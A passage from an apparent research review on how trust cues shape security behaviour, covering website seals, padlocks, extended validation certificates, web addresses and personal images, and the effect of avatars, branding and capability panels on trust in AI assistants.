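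TRUSTe's website seal was subject to adverse selection, in which the participants with the most to hide are the keenest to join, much as people in poor health are the keenest to buy health insurance. The seal cost up to $7,999 a year, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, so a bad site paid no more than a good one and may have had more to gain. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and, by its own account, none of them required a member to change anything.

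TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That shows the process had some effect, but not that certified sites were safer than others. TRUSTe and Edelman were also measuring different things. TRUSTe certified how a site handled personal information, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. Edelman's measure is closer to what visitors probably took the seal to mean. He discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

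The BBBOnLine seal seems to have done better, and Edelman credits its stricter checks. The evidence is weak, though, because the result is based on three bad sites. He finds no statistically significant benefit in any of his regressions, and the estimated effect is negative for sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Strict checks were also hard to scale. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

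Edelman suggests that worthless seals survived because some visitors learned to ignore them slowly or not at all. Otherwise, sites should eventually have stopped paying for them. A scheme that starts with reputable members can benefit from their reputation for years while less trustworthy sites join. In line with this explanation, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had no safety data from the early years and had to assume that sites had not changed since.

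### Why people use cues anyway

Few people estimate a likelihood ratio before pasting a command. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, two theories of persuasion, describe what they do instead. In both, as Liao and Sundar explain, people can either evaluate the content carefully or apply rules of thumb to the cues around it. They tend to use the cues when they lack the motivation or ability to evaluate the content.

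Ability matters a great deal for AI-issued instructions. Most readers of the December 2025 disk-space guides couldn't have judged the encoded command however hard they tried, so they had only the website, the layout and the tone to go by. In Chaiken's model, both kinds of thinking can happen at once, so a familiar logo can also influence how a careful reader interprets an ambiguous step.

In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) examines which features of a technology trigger the rules of thumb. The model is named after modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Modality is the form of the content, and pictures can make it seem more real. Agency concerns who or what appears to be the source, so approval from other users suggests that a message is sound. Interactivity, such as being able to customise a page, gives users a sense of control. Navigability covers the ways to move around, and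 a page with many links can seem thorough even to someone who opens none of them. Sundar describes 29 such rules of thumb. A related one, that machines are more reliable than people, could make a false guide more convincing because it looks like a chatbot's answer.

According to B. J. Fogg's prominence-interpretation theory, a cue affects trust only if people notice it and decide what it means. When Fogg surveyed 2,500 people about websites, they mentioned the look of the design more often than any other feature. Under this theory, the label "Content is user-generated and unverified" on Claude artifacts could fail because readers don't see it, or because they see it and think it refers to something the AI generated for them.

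Trust transfer, the idea that confidence in one source passes to another that seems connected to it, may explain the "Plus 5.6" attack. A visitor who trusted ChatGPT had some reason to trust its link to a "backup domain", and might then have trusted the page behind the link. The connection to OpenAI was real at the first step, but the attackers had invented the backup.

These theories are compatible, and none implies that using cues is foolish. A rule of thumb such as "the company's own website has the right instructions" works well until impostors can publish there.

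### The cost of checking

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Advice costs time for everyone who follows it, but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. On Herley's account, a piece of advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley applied this to the advice to read web addresses carefully. He put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Someone on the minimum wage earned that in under three minutes, so if following the advice took longer than that per year, the user's time was worth more than the money saved, even if the advice prevented every loss. Victims also spend time clearing up, but this adds little. If 0.37% of users fall victim each year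 and each spends 10 hours on it, the average is 2.2 minutes per user, whereas checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year.

He also notes that reading an address can sometimes reveal a bad site but never proves that a site is safe. Malicious guides hosted on real AI company domains are an extreme example, because even a user who checked the address perfectly would have found nothing wrong.

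Herley's figures don't apply directly to pasted commands. He assumed that banks refund most stolen money, but someone whose cryptocurrency wallet is emptied often gets nothing back. He also uses averages, and someone who could not afford a large loss may reasonably go to more trouble to avoid it than the average loss would justify. The effort of checking also differs, because people read web addresses all day but most seldom paste a command.

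Suppose checking a command takes one minute and always works, and an infection wastes 10 hours. Someone who pastes one command a month spends 12 minutes a year on checks, which saves time on average if the chance of infection would otherwise be above 2% a year. A programmer who pastes ten commands on each of 250 working days spends nearly 42 hours, so the checks would have to prevent more than four infections a year to save time. Checking every command is therefore least worthwhile for programmers, whom the attackers in Trend Micro's study mostly targeted. Checking would be easier to justify if the loss were larger or if programmers checked only commands from unfamiliar authors.

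Herley shows that ignoring advice can be the better choice on average, but not that people ignore it because they have judged that following it isn't worth the effort. Someone who never thinks about security would behave the same way. Varying the stakes or the effort of checking would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What should happen when stakes or costs change

| Account | If the stakes rise | If checking becomes cheap |
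|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood and heuristic-systematic models | People examine the content more closely, if they are able to judge it | More people can judge the content, so cues matter less |
| MAIN model | Little change while the page offers the same cues | A visible way to check may itself raise trust |
| Prominence-interpretation theory | People notice more cues but may still misread them | Little change unless people notice and understand the result |
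| Trust transfer | Little change while the sources still seem connected | Trust falls if the check shows that they are not |
| Herley | People check more, or give up on the task, once the expected loss exceeds the cost | People check more, even at the same stakes |

Only the entry for Herley comes more or less directly from his formula. The others are inferences from theories not designed for pasted commands.

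The accounts differ most clearly when the reader can't understand a command. Herley's argument implies that higher stakes should make people less willing to run it, because the expected loss grows while the benefit stays the same. The persuasion models imply that a worried reader who still can't judge the command will keep using the cues. On Fogg's theory, higher stakes could even make a nervous user trust the guide more, if they look at the address bar for the first time, see claude.ai and conclude that Anthropic wrote it.

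Herley's account and the MAIN model also differ on the effect of a button that lets users check a command with little effort. Herley would expect people to press it and act on the result. Under the MAIN model, the button might reassure even people who never press it, just as unopened links can make a page seem thorough. An experiment could test this by showing the button to only some users and counting how many run a harmful command without pressing it. It should also count how many run harmless commands, to tell whether users have become better at spotting harmful commands or just less willing to run any command.

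There is some evidence that people respond to stakes. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018) reports an experiment in which people who signed up for a game chose whether to turn on two-factor authentication, an extra login step that protects an account. About half of the choices were rational in Herley's sense, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no decision. But people at higher risk turned the protection on more often and also made the rational choice more often. This fits Herley's argument, although the persuasion models predict the same thing for a choice that people can understand.

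In real conversations, people do sometimes question an AI. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The records can't show whether those cases had the most at stake, and they don't include checks that users made elsewhere without mentioning them. Asking the assistant takes only a few seconds, but the answer comes from the same system that made the claim.

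## What have studies of padlocks, certificates and web addresses found?

Few phishing sites had a padlock before 2017, so until then it was a useful cue. In the mid-2000s, researchers began testing whether people looked at padlocks, certificates and web addresses, and how they interpreted them. Mostly, people either ignored these indicators or read too much into them.

An indicator can fail because people don't notice it, because they think it means more than it does, or because they read it correctly but need to know something it doesn't show. These failures need different remedies. A bigger padlock might be easier to notice, for example, but it would also reassure more of the people who think it means a site is honest.

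### Indicators that people don't notice

In Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst's *Why Phishing Works* (2006), 22 university staff and students judged whether 19 websites were real or fake. Seven were real, nine were copies of actual phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers built using advanced tricks. Participants knew that some of the sites were fake, and they explained their reasoning as they went.

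Five participants judged the sites only by the contents of the page and never looked at the address bar. They got the five lowest scores, from 6 to 9 out of 19. Eight others also read the address but missed every sign of HTTPS, and only seven people used the browser's padlock. Averaged over the sites, participants accepted 75% of the real ones and 47% of the fakes. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told real sites from fake ones, of only about 0.76.

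The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Twenty of the 22 participants accepted it, and only one spotted the second v. Many liked the design, which included an animated bear, and one person thought the animation would take a lot of effort to copy. One of those fooled was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who checked all the browser's indicators and thought the address matched the one he remembered.

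Participants also rejected real sites. The broker E*Trade had a genuine page for mobile phones with a plain design and another company's domain name, and 77% of participants called it a fake.

Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) repeated the exercise with newer browsers and an eye tracker in *Why phishing still works*. Their participants detected 53% of the phishing sites, the same share as in the 2006 study, and spent very little time looking at the browser's indicators. The two studies used different sites, so the exact match is partly luck, but nine years of browser redesigns and publicity about phishing had made no obvious difference.

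*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, who were not told to look for fakes. The researchers asked them to do routine tasks on the bank's website, such as finding the date of their last statement. During the third task, software on the laptop removed the padlock and the "https" from the password page. All 63 people whose responses the researchers could confirm typed in the password, including 27 who were using their own bank accounts.

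At least three of the participants knew about HTTPS, because they mentioned it in a questionnaire afterwards. But a padlock protects people from an impostor site that lacks one only if they notice that it is missing from a page that otherwise looks normal.

Google later tested a more prominent indicator on a much larger scale. Chrome used to show a site owner's verified legal name next to the address if the site had an extended validation certificate. For *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), Google hid the name from 1% of people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of users, and most of the data came from two weeks in January 2019.

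| On sites with the certificate | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site-information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Users opened that panel by clicking the name, which was a large target, so some clicks may have been accidental. Thompson and colleagues looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with these certificates. One site had fewer visits when Chrome hid the name, about 14 per user instead of 19, although the researchers couldn't adjust for how much each person browsed.

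The experiment is a good test of one kind of attack, in which a fake site matches the real one in everything except the owner's name. But every site in the experiment was genuine and had the right address, so it could not show whether the missing name would make someone at a misspelt address check more carefully.

### Indicators that people misunderstand

When Dhamija and colleagues asked what the padlock meant, ten of the 22 participants gave a roughly correct answer, that it protects data on its way to the site. Four didn't know, and five mentioned security but couldn't say what was secure. Some participants trusted a padlock inside the page more than the browser's own, although anyone who makes a web page can put a picture of a padlock on it.

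Sixteen years later, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States the same question in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), and let them choose several meanings. Of these users, 70% chose the correct meaning, that the connection to the website is secure, but 74% thought that the website itself was secure, and 51% that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% chose the correct meaning alone.

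That 11% became the best-known number in this literature, but it is easy to misread because most of the other 89% also knew that the padlock had to do with the connection. They believed other things about it as well. Only 30% of the whole sample missed the correct meaning altogether.

The extra beliefs make people more trusting. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues had earlier asked the same people to assess an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of the people who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The paper also cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which more people clicked on phishing links or typed passwords into phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

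Teaching people about an indicator can backfire. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues had 27 people log in to PayPal and the Bank of the West, then judge whether 12 pages claiming to belong to one or the other were genuine. They used Internet Explorer 7, which turned the address bar green for sites with extended validation. One group saw no green bars, another saw them without an explanation, and a third saw them and read part of the browser's help file.

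The green bar did not help people spot the fakes, and nobody who saw it without an explanation reported using it. Across all the groups, participants accepted lookalike addresses 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning. They accepted 63% of the "picture-in-picture" pages, on which the researchers had drawn a fake browser window, with its own address bar and padlock, inside the real one. Three people rejected all of these pages, two because some of the fake window's features didn't work and one because they distrusted every pop-up.

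People who had read the help file were generally more willing to accept pages as genuine. They did better on a real PayPal page that looked odd, but they fell for picture-in-picture fakes more often than the group without green bars did. The help file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers took this to mean that a page without a warning must be genuine. In signal detection terms, the training seems to have lowered their criterion for accepting a page without improving their ability to tell real pages from fakes. However, the groups were very small, and the result for the fakes only just reached statistical significance.

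Web addresses are easy to misread because the part that identifies the site comes at the end of the domain name. For instance, bofa.com.sign-in.info belongs to whoever registered sign-in.info, not to Bank of America. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, showed 94 Americans a series of addresses without any web page and asked which site each one led to. Participants were right about 93% of the real addresses but only 40% of the disguised ones. They did fairly well on misspelled addresses (70% right) and worst on those with a long string of text in front of the true domain (26%).

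Most participants, 69 of the 94, mainly looked for the name of an organisation. This may explain why participants did well on real addresses but poorly on fake ones, where an impostor can put a famous name almost anywhere. The 15 who looked for the domain name did slightly better, typically getting 62.5% of all the addresses right, compared with 55.5% for those who looked for an organisation. All but three participants said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a web address.

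Browsers make the domain name stand out to help users identify the site. In Reynolds and colleagues' study, this and similar aids raised the share of correct answers from 56% to 61%. Thompson and colleagues tested seven designs on 1,180 people, using a picture of Google's login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to TinyURL. When asked to name the site, 85% said Google. None of the designs made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. One participant who felt very comfortable explained that the address "looks like a Google page should".

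People give some weight to web addresses. In *Deceit and Deception*, a large study of what makes phishing pages seem authentic, a plausible address did much more to make a page convincing than signs of encryption did.

### Indicators that answer a different question

Even a user who reads an accurate security indicator correctly can reach the wrong conclusion. A padlock, for instance, shows that a connection is secure but not who is at the other end.

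Extended validation was supposed to fill this gap by naming a company, but companies in different places can have the same name. As Thompson and colleagues recount, the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in a different US state from the well-known payments company and got an extended validation certificate for it. Another researcher got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Both companies existed, so both certificates were accurate. The finance site Mint had a certificate that named its owner, Intuit, which could worry a careful customer for no reason.

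Chrome showed a country code beside the company's name, which in principle could help users spot a foreign company with the same name (though not Carroll's, which was also American). Thompson and colleagues tested this by showing 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a picture of a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some of them saw a wrong code, such as Russia's or Mexico's. No more than 8% of the Americans and 5% of the Britons in any group mentioned anything strange about the code, and the code had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt. One person noticed the Mexican code on the PayPal page but decided that it seemed legitimate, since recognizing the error required knowing where PayPal is incorporated.

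Banks made a similar mistake with personal images. A customer chose a picture when signing up, and the bank displayed it above the password box at every login. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were on its real site. But an impostor can pass the customer's details on to the bank, collect the picture and display it. One participant in Schechter and colleagues' study ignored a full-page security warning and gave the picture as the reason.

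The malicious guides on claude.ai belong here too, since even a perfect score on Reynolds and colleagues' test would not have protected their readers.

### Was extended validation a good cue that people ignored?

Companies that sell certificates argue that browsers removed useful evidence. In *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast from the certificate seller Sectigo, the hosts complain that Chrome and Firefox were about to remove the site owner's name from the address bar, even though sites with extended validation were much less likely to be malicious. They rely on two academic studies.

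*Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (2019), by Saltaformaggio and Konte of Georgia Tech, checked 2.6 million domains that had extended validation against blacklists, records of the domains that malware contacts, and criminals' posts on underground forums. It found matches for 382 domains. Sectigo's claim that 99.99% of such sites were clean comes from this study.

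The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Saltaformaggio and Konte don't report how many sites with ordinary certificates were clean. Most websites are not on a blacklist, so the share of clean sites among those without extended validation might also be very high. Saltaformaggio and Konte also didn't look specifically for phishing, and their matches include some innocent sites, such as the Bank of Montreal's careers page, which matched because a criminal had shown an interest in the bank. The statistics also contain a slip, since the paper concludes that the true rate of abuse is below 0.013%, but 382 out of 2.6 million is nearly 0.015%.

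The other study, *Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), does compare the certificates of phishing sites with those of harmless ones. According to Sectigo's account of the study, extended validation certificates made up 0.4% of about 10,000 certificates from phishing sites and 7% of about 40,000 from harmless sites. The likelihood ratio is 17.5, so having such a certificate is strong evidence in a site's favour. This fits APWG's later finding that phishers hardly ever had one.

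But people needed protection on the sites without extended validation. By the same figures, 93% of harmless sites and 99.6% of phishing sites lacked it, so its absence had a likelihood ratio of 0.93 and barely helped visitors tell the two apart. A missing green bar was a warning sign only to someone who remembered that the bank's site normally had one. One of the podcast's hosts says he does remember, and feels uneasy when the bar is missing.

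Sectigo's hosts compare removing the name to taking the seat belts out of cars because some people don't wear them, and say nobody has explained what users gain from its removal. Users gain at least a little, since the name could also reassure them about the wrong company. Hardly anybody in Google's experiment was using the name anyway. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Sectigo sells the certificates and everyone on Thompson's team worked for Google, which makes Chrome.

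### Personal images on websites and phones

In Schechter and colleagues' next task, the bank's login page had neither HTTPS nor the customer's personal image. Instead of the image, the page showed a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, with "maintenance" misspelt. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without their image, but 58 of 60 people logged in anyway.

Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015) got a much better result on phones in *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*. They gave 221 people, mostly under 30, an app for an invented bank. Most chose a photo from their own phone, and the app displayed it whenever they logged in. After three tasks on three days and a short break, the app simulated an attack in which a fake login screen covers the real one.

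| What appeared in place of the image | People who entered their password |
|---|---|
| Upgrade notice, own bank account (Schechter) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Upgrade notice, invented customer's account (Schechter) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Nothing (Marforio) | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| Maintenance notice (Marforio) | 25 of 54 (46%) |
| A different photo from the phone (Marforio) | 33 of 56 (59%) |

Marforio and colleagues also had a group of 56 people whose app never used images, and all of them entered their passwords. This exaggerates the contrast, because the fake screen was identical to the one they were used to. The important result is that half of the people with an image refused to log in.

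It isn't clear why the image worked so much better on phones. Marforio and colleagues point out that a phone's login screen has little else on it. Their participants had also read about the image only a week earlier and had chosen their own picture. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (2014) found that habit, higher pay and stronger hints about security did not change how well such images worked. That is some evidence against the recent instructions explaining the difference, but nobody seems to have run the same test on both a phone and a computer.

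The poor result on the bank's website may not settle whether images are worthwhile. A reader of one critique of Schechter and colleagues' study pointed out that an image costs a bank very little, so stopping 8% of attacks could be well worth the expense. That calculation would also have to include customers who feel safe because an impostor has shown them the right image.

### Do people behave the same way when their own money is at risk?

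Many of these studies used invented accounts or pictures of websites, so a careless participant had nothing to lose. Schechter and colleagues tested how much this matters by having 28 of their 67 participants use their own bank accounts. The other 39 played a doctor doing some banking, and 20 of them read instructions saying that the doctor worried about password security.

The difference showed up in the final task, when a full-page browser warning replaced the login page and advised people not to continue. Of the people using their own accounts, 36% still entered their passwords, compared with 63% of the role-players. Over the whole study, people using their own accounts behaved significantly more securely than the role-players as a group, but not significantly more securely than the role-players who hadn't heard about the doctor's worries. The role-players who had heard about them were,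 if anything, the most careless.

Role-playing therefore exaggerates how readily people ignore an obvious warning. But it can't explain why they overlooked the missing padlock, because nobody reacted to that even when their own account was at stake. Half of Marforio and colleagues' participants entered their passwords, but that share may also be an overestimate, since some said afterwards that they knew it was a test and had nothing to lose.

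Andrew Patrick's *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007) argues that even people using their own accounts were not behaving naturally. They were in a Harvard classroom, working through a formal list of banking tasks, and would fail a task if they refused to log in. People in experiments tend to do what they think the researchers want. Patrick suggests hiding the purpose better, for example by asking people to draw up an investment plan that requires them to look up their bank balance.

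He also thinks that the study lost its most cautious volunteers. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and five said they had forgotten their login details, which may have been an excuse. Even if all eight had been in the own-account group and had refused to log in without their image, most of the group would still have logged in (23 of 33 people, or 70%, instead of 92%).

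Other studies probably made people look more careful than they are. Dhamija, Jackson, Reynolds and their colleagues all told participants to work out which site they were looking at, which people seldom do at home. Google's experiment avoids both problems, because its subjects were using their own accounts and were not thinking about an experiment.

The finding that people neglect padlocks and certificates is well supported. It appeared in a classroom with real accounts, in laboratories and, for extended validation, among millions of Chrome users. The exact percentages from the early studies deserve little weight, because those studies had only 22 to 67 participants, many of them students. Studies of personal images have produced conflicting results, which may depend on the device.

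### How Chrome gave up the padlock

Browser warnings worked better than padlocks in some of these studies. In Jackson and colleagues' study, a yellow warning in the address bar cut the share of lookalike pages that participants accepted from 48% to 11%, and nobody accepted the page that the browser blocked. But a warning has to be hard to dismiss. When Dhamija and colleagues' participants saw a pop-up about a suspicious certificate, 15 of the 22 clicked "OK" without reading it. Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should focus on interrupting people on suspicious sites and stop relying on them to notice a reassuring symbol.

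But removing a familiar symbol could scare people away from legitimate sites. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues tested this with their unfamiliar shop. One group saw the usual padlock, another saw a two-slider settings icon, and a third saw no icon.

| | Padlock | Sliders | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably go ahead with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
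| Would probably go ahead, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |

People who didn't mention the padlock were about equally willing to order with it (63%) and with no icon (61%). Nearly all of the overall difference in willingness came from a minority who looked for the padlock and cared a great deal about it. After seeing Chrome's information panel, which says in words that the connection is secure, 78% of those who had noticed the padlock was missing said they would probably order after all.

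These results seem to clash with those of Schechter and colleagues, whose participants all carried on without a padlock. Survey respondents had to assess the shop's security, which led some of them to look for a padlock, while the bank's customers were busy with another task. HTTPS had also become normal by 2022, so its absence was more surprising. The respondents also only said what they would do, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues doubt that the percentages would apply to real shopping.

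Safari removed the website owner's name from the address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel behind the padlock in autumn 2019. In May 2023 Google announced that Chrome would drop the padlock as well, citing research in which only 11% of participants correctly understood it. Chrome replaced it with a sliders icon that September and kept the words "Not secure" for sites without encryption. Chrome shows the same icon for a bank, a phishing site with HTTPS and a stranger's shared chat on claude.ai.

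## Do avatars, logos and seals change how far people trust and obey an AI?

AI companies choose much of what people see around an answer, such as the assistant's face, the logo, the list of functions and any seal of approval. Most experiments on these cues measure how much people say they trust the assistant, and the same kind of cue often raises the ratings in one study but not in another. Far fewer experiments measure what people then do, and those have found little effect so far.

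### Human likeness

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. Designers encourage it by giving an assistant a face, a name, a voice or a chatty manner.

On average, people trust humanlike AI more. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human likeness and trust. The correlation was stronger when the AI acted as a servant than as a colleague, and when people dealt with it remotely. *Talking body* describes two earlier meta-analyses with similar results, one of 78 robot studies with about 6,000 participants and one of robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service with about 11,000.

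These averages are a poor guide to what a new avatar would do, because they combine robots with chatbots, and faces with voices, movement and personality. Some of the research also measures how humanlike an AI seems to people, without changing how it looks. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots, found that this perception correlates with trust, though less strongly in individualist cultures. But people who already trust a chatbot may come to see it as more human, so the correlation doesn't show that adding a face would make them trust it.

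Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people a financial assistant with various combinations of humanlike features. The features made the assistant seem more human but did not directly change trust. People who saw the assistant as more human trusted it more, and through that trust they thought its advice less risky. Among participants who knew little about finance, seeing the assistant as human was associated with more confidence in its competence and a lower sense of risk, but among those who knew a lot, it was associated with a higher sense of risk. If the same is true of software, a humanlike assistant would most reassure the people least able to understand a command.

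Experiments that isolate an AI's appearance have produced conflicting results. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people trusted a human-looking counsellor and a machine-looking one about equally. But this is weak evidence about the effect of human likeness, because participants rated the machine-looking counsellor as more humanlike.

*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* reports the opposite result for medical chatbots. Eighty people rated chatbots that looked slightly, moderately or very human, and trust rose steeply with human likeness. Appearance accounted for about 90% of the variation in trust left after removing the effects of other factors and each person's general level of trust, which is a very large effect for a change of picture. Every participant rated all three kinds, so they could compare them and perhaps guess what the researchers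 expected, whereas users of a real assistant normally see only one avatar.

An avatar's realism may also affect trust. Neuroscience News' *Realistic AI Avatars Boost Trust in Science Communication* describes a study in which nearly 500 people rated realistic avatars as more competent, benevolent and trustworthy than cartoon-like ones. This goes against the "uncanny valley", the idea that almost-human figures unsettle people. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on that idea, finds that human likeness often raises trust, but too much of it can cause discomfort.

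None of these findings shows that an avatar led anyone to follow an instruction. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found mixed results even for ratings, and the few results on behaviour are no clearer. In one experiment, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, presenting the agent as more human affected whether people accepted its advice, but only when the analysis controlled for how competent they thought the agent was.

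The effect of a friendly manner on how well users calibrate their trust may be more worrying than its effect on first impressions. *Talking body* describes an experiment in which a "smiling voice" increased trust and sustained it despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. A study that measures trust once, before the assistant has made any mistakes, can't detect this lasting effect.

### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

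Many organisations offer a commercial AI model under their own name. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of students and staff at a German university that had done this. The university's chatbot used GPT-4o by default, and ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4o at the time. Of the 526 participants, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each one.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
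|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Invented facts noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Caution about invented facts | 4.18 | 4.13 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. People said they trusted the university's chatbot more but checked its answers just as carefully. However, the questions about caution did not form a reliable scale, and they relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour.

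The university's logo and colours may not explain the extra trust in its chatbot, which differed from ChatGPT in many other ways. The university kept chats out of model training, processed the data within the EU and made the chatbot available only on its own network. It offered help pages and training sessions, and the chatbot showed how much of the monthly allowance was left. The chatbot also used a setting that made answers less random, and it lacked the reminder under ChatGPT's text box that the AI can make mistakes. People used it almost entirely for study or work, whereas they also used ChatGPT privately. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings, and Hannig and colleagues say the cause remains an open question.

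The university's name was a reasonable guide to privacy, given the safeguards behind it, though not all users knew the details. Only 22% answered all five questions correctly in a short quiz about the chatbot. The name did not indicate how accurate the chatbot was. Hannig and colleagues gave both chatbots 50 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, and the university's chatbot answered 25 falsely, compared with 19 for ChatGPT. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the users' impression that the university's chatbot invented less. On a separate test of recognising invented answers, the university's chatbot scored slightly higher, at 72% against 70%.

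The survey also allows a rough test of trust transfer. People who trusted the university most gave higher ratings to both its chatbot and ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT has nothing to do with the university. They did not show the biggest gap between the two, as they should have if trust had passed from the university to its chatbot. This suggests that some people are more trusting than others.

The difference in trust also disappeared in a comparison of 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT. People may exaggerate a difference when they rate both products in one questionnaire. Or those who use only one chatbot may have picked the one they trusted, which would make the two groups' ratings similar.

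*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Neither brand reputation nor ChatGPT's human likeness predicted their trust in it. The strongest predictors were how expert the students thought ChatGPT was and how they judged its ethical risks. Frequent users gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for infrequent users. Students who said they understood how such models work trusted it less than the others did.

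This is evidence against the idea that students trust ChatGPT mainly for its name or its human manner. But they all rated ChatGPT, so the survey can't show how they would react to identical answers under an unknown name. With only 115 people, it also had less than an 80% chance of detecting a correlation weaker than about 0.26, and two-thirds of the students were studying computer science.

### Lists of functions and panels of reasons

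In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways an assistant can advertise its abilities, using 270 Reddit users in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that placed a panel labelled "AI Assistant" beside a Reddit discussion about COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of them, the panel contained only a summary of the post, while the rest also got topic tags and a fact-check. Independently of this, about half of the participants also saw a box called "Why this analysis", which gave brief reasons for the output. Everyone saw the same post, comments and scores, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than one between two real chatbots.

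Afterwards, participants rated how many functions the assistant had, how intelligent it was and how much it seemed like a person. They also rated their trust in its ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it had their interests in mind).

Mao and colleagues tested the main effects of two cues on six outcomes, 12 effects in all. Even if neither cue did anything, 12 independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result 46% of the time, so they corrected for the number of tests. The only effect that remained significant was that people who saw three functions were more likely to say that the assistant had many functions (a standardised effect of 0.40). Neither cue reliably changed how intelligent, humanlike or trustworthy the assistant seemed. About three-quarters of the people who had the box of reasons noticed it, so it did not fail mainly because people overlooked it.

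Small effects remain possible. Before the correction, the extra functions seemed to raise perceived intelligence slightly, and the reasons seemed to raise perceived benevolence. The best estimate is that three functions raised trust in the assistant's ability by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The three-function panel also contained more text, which might explain any effect it had.

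The same experiment shows that correlations between ratings can be misleading. When Mao and colleagues displayed more functions, perceived intelligence changed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant after the correction. Yet people who thought the assistant had many functions also rated it as much more intelligent, with a standardised coefficient of 0.60, and people who thought it intelligent trusted it more in all three ways. From those correlations alone, a company might conclude that displaying more functions would increase trust. A generally good or bad impression of the assistant may have pushed all the ratings up or down together. The same could be true of the studies in which people who see a chatbot as more human also trust it more.

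Human likeness had a narrower link to trust here. Among people who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more humanlike thought it more benevolent, but not significantly more able or honest. If a humanlike design does cause that belief, it could be dangerous in a malicious guide, where the harm often comes from the author's intentions rather than from faulty commands.

### Certificates and mathematical proofs

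A seal can show users that somebody has checked an AI. The strongest kind of check is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a limited number of cases. For example, formal verification could prove that an investment program never recommends a risky portfolio to anyone who has asked for a safe one.

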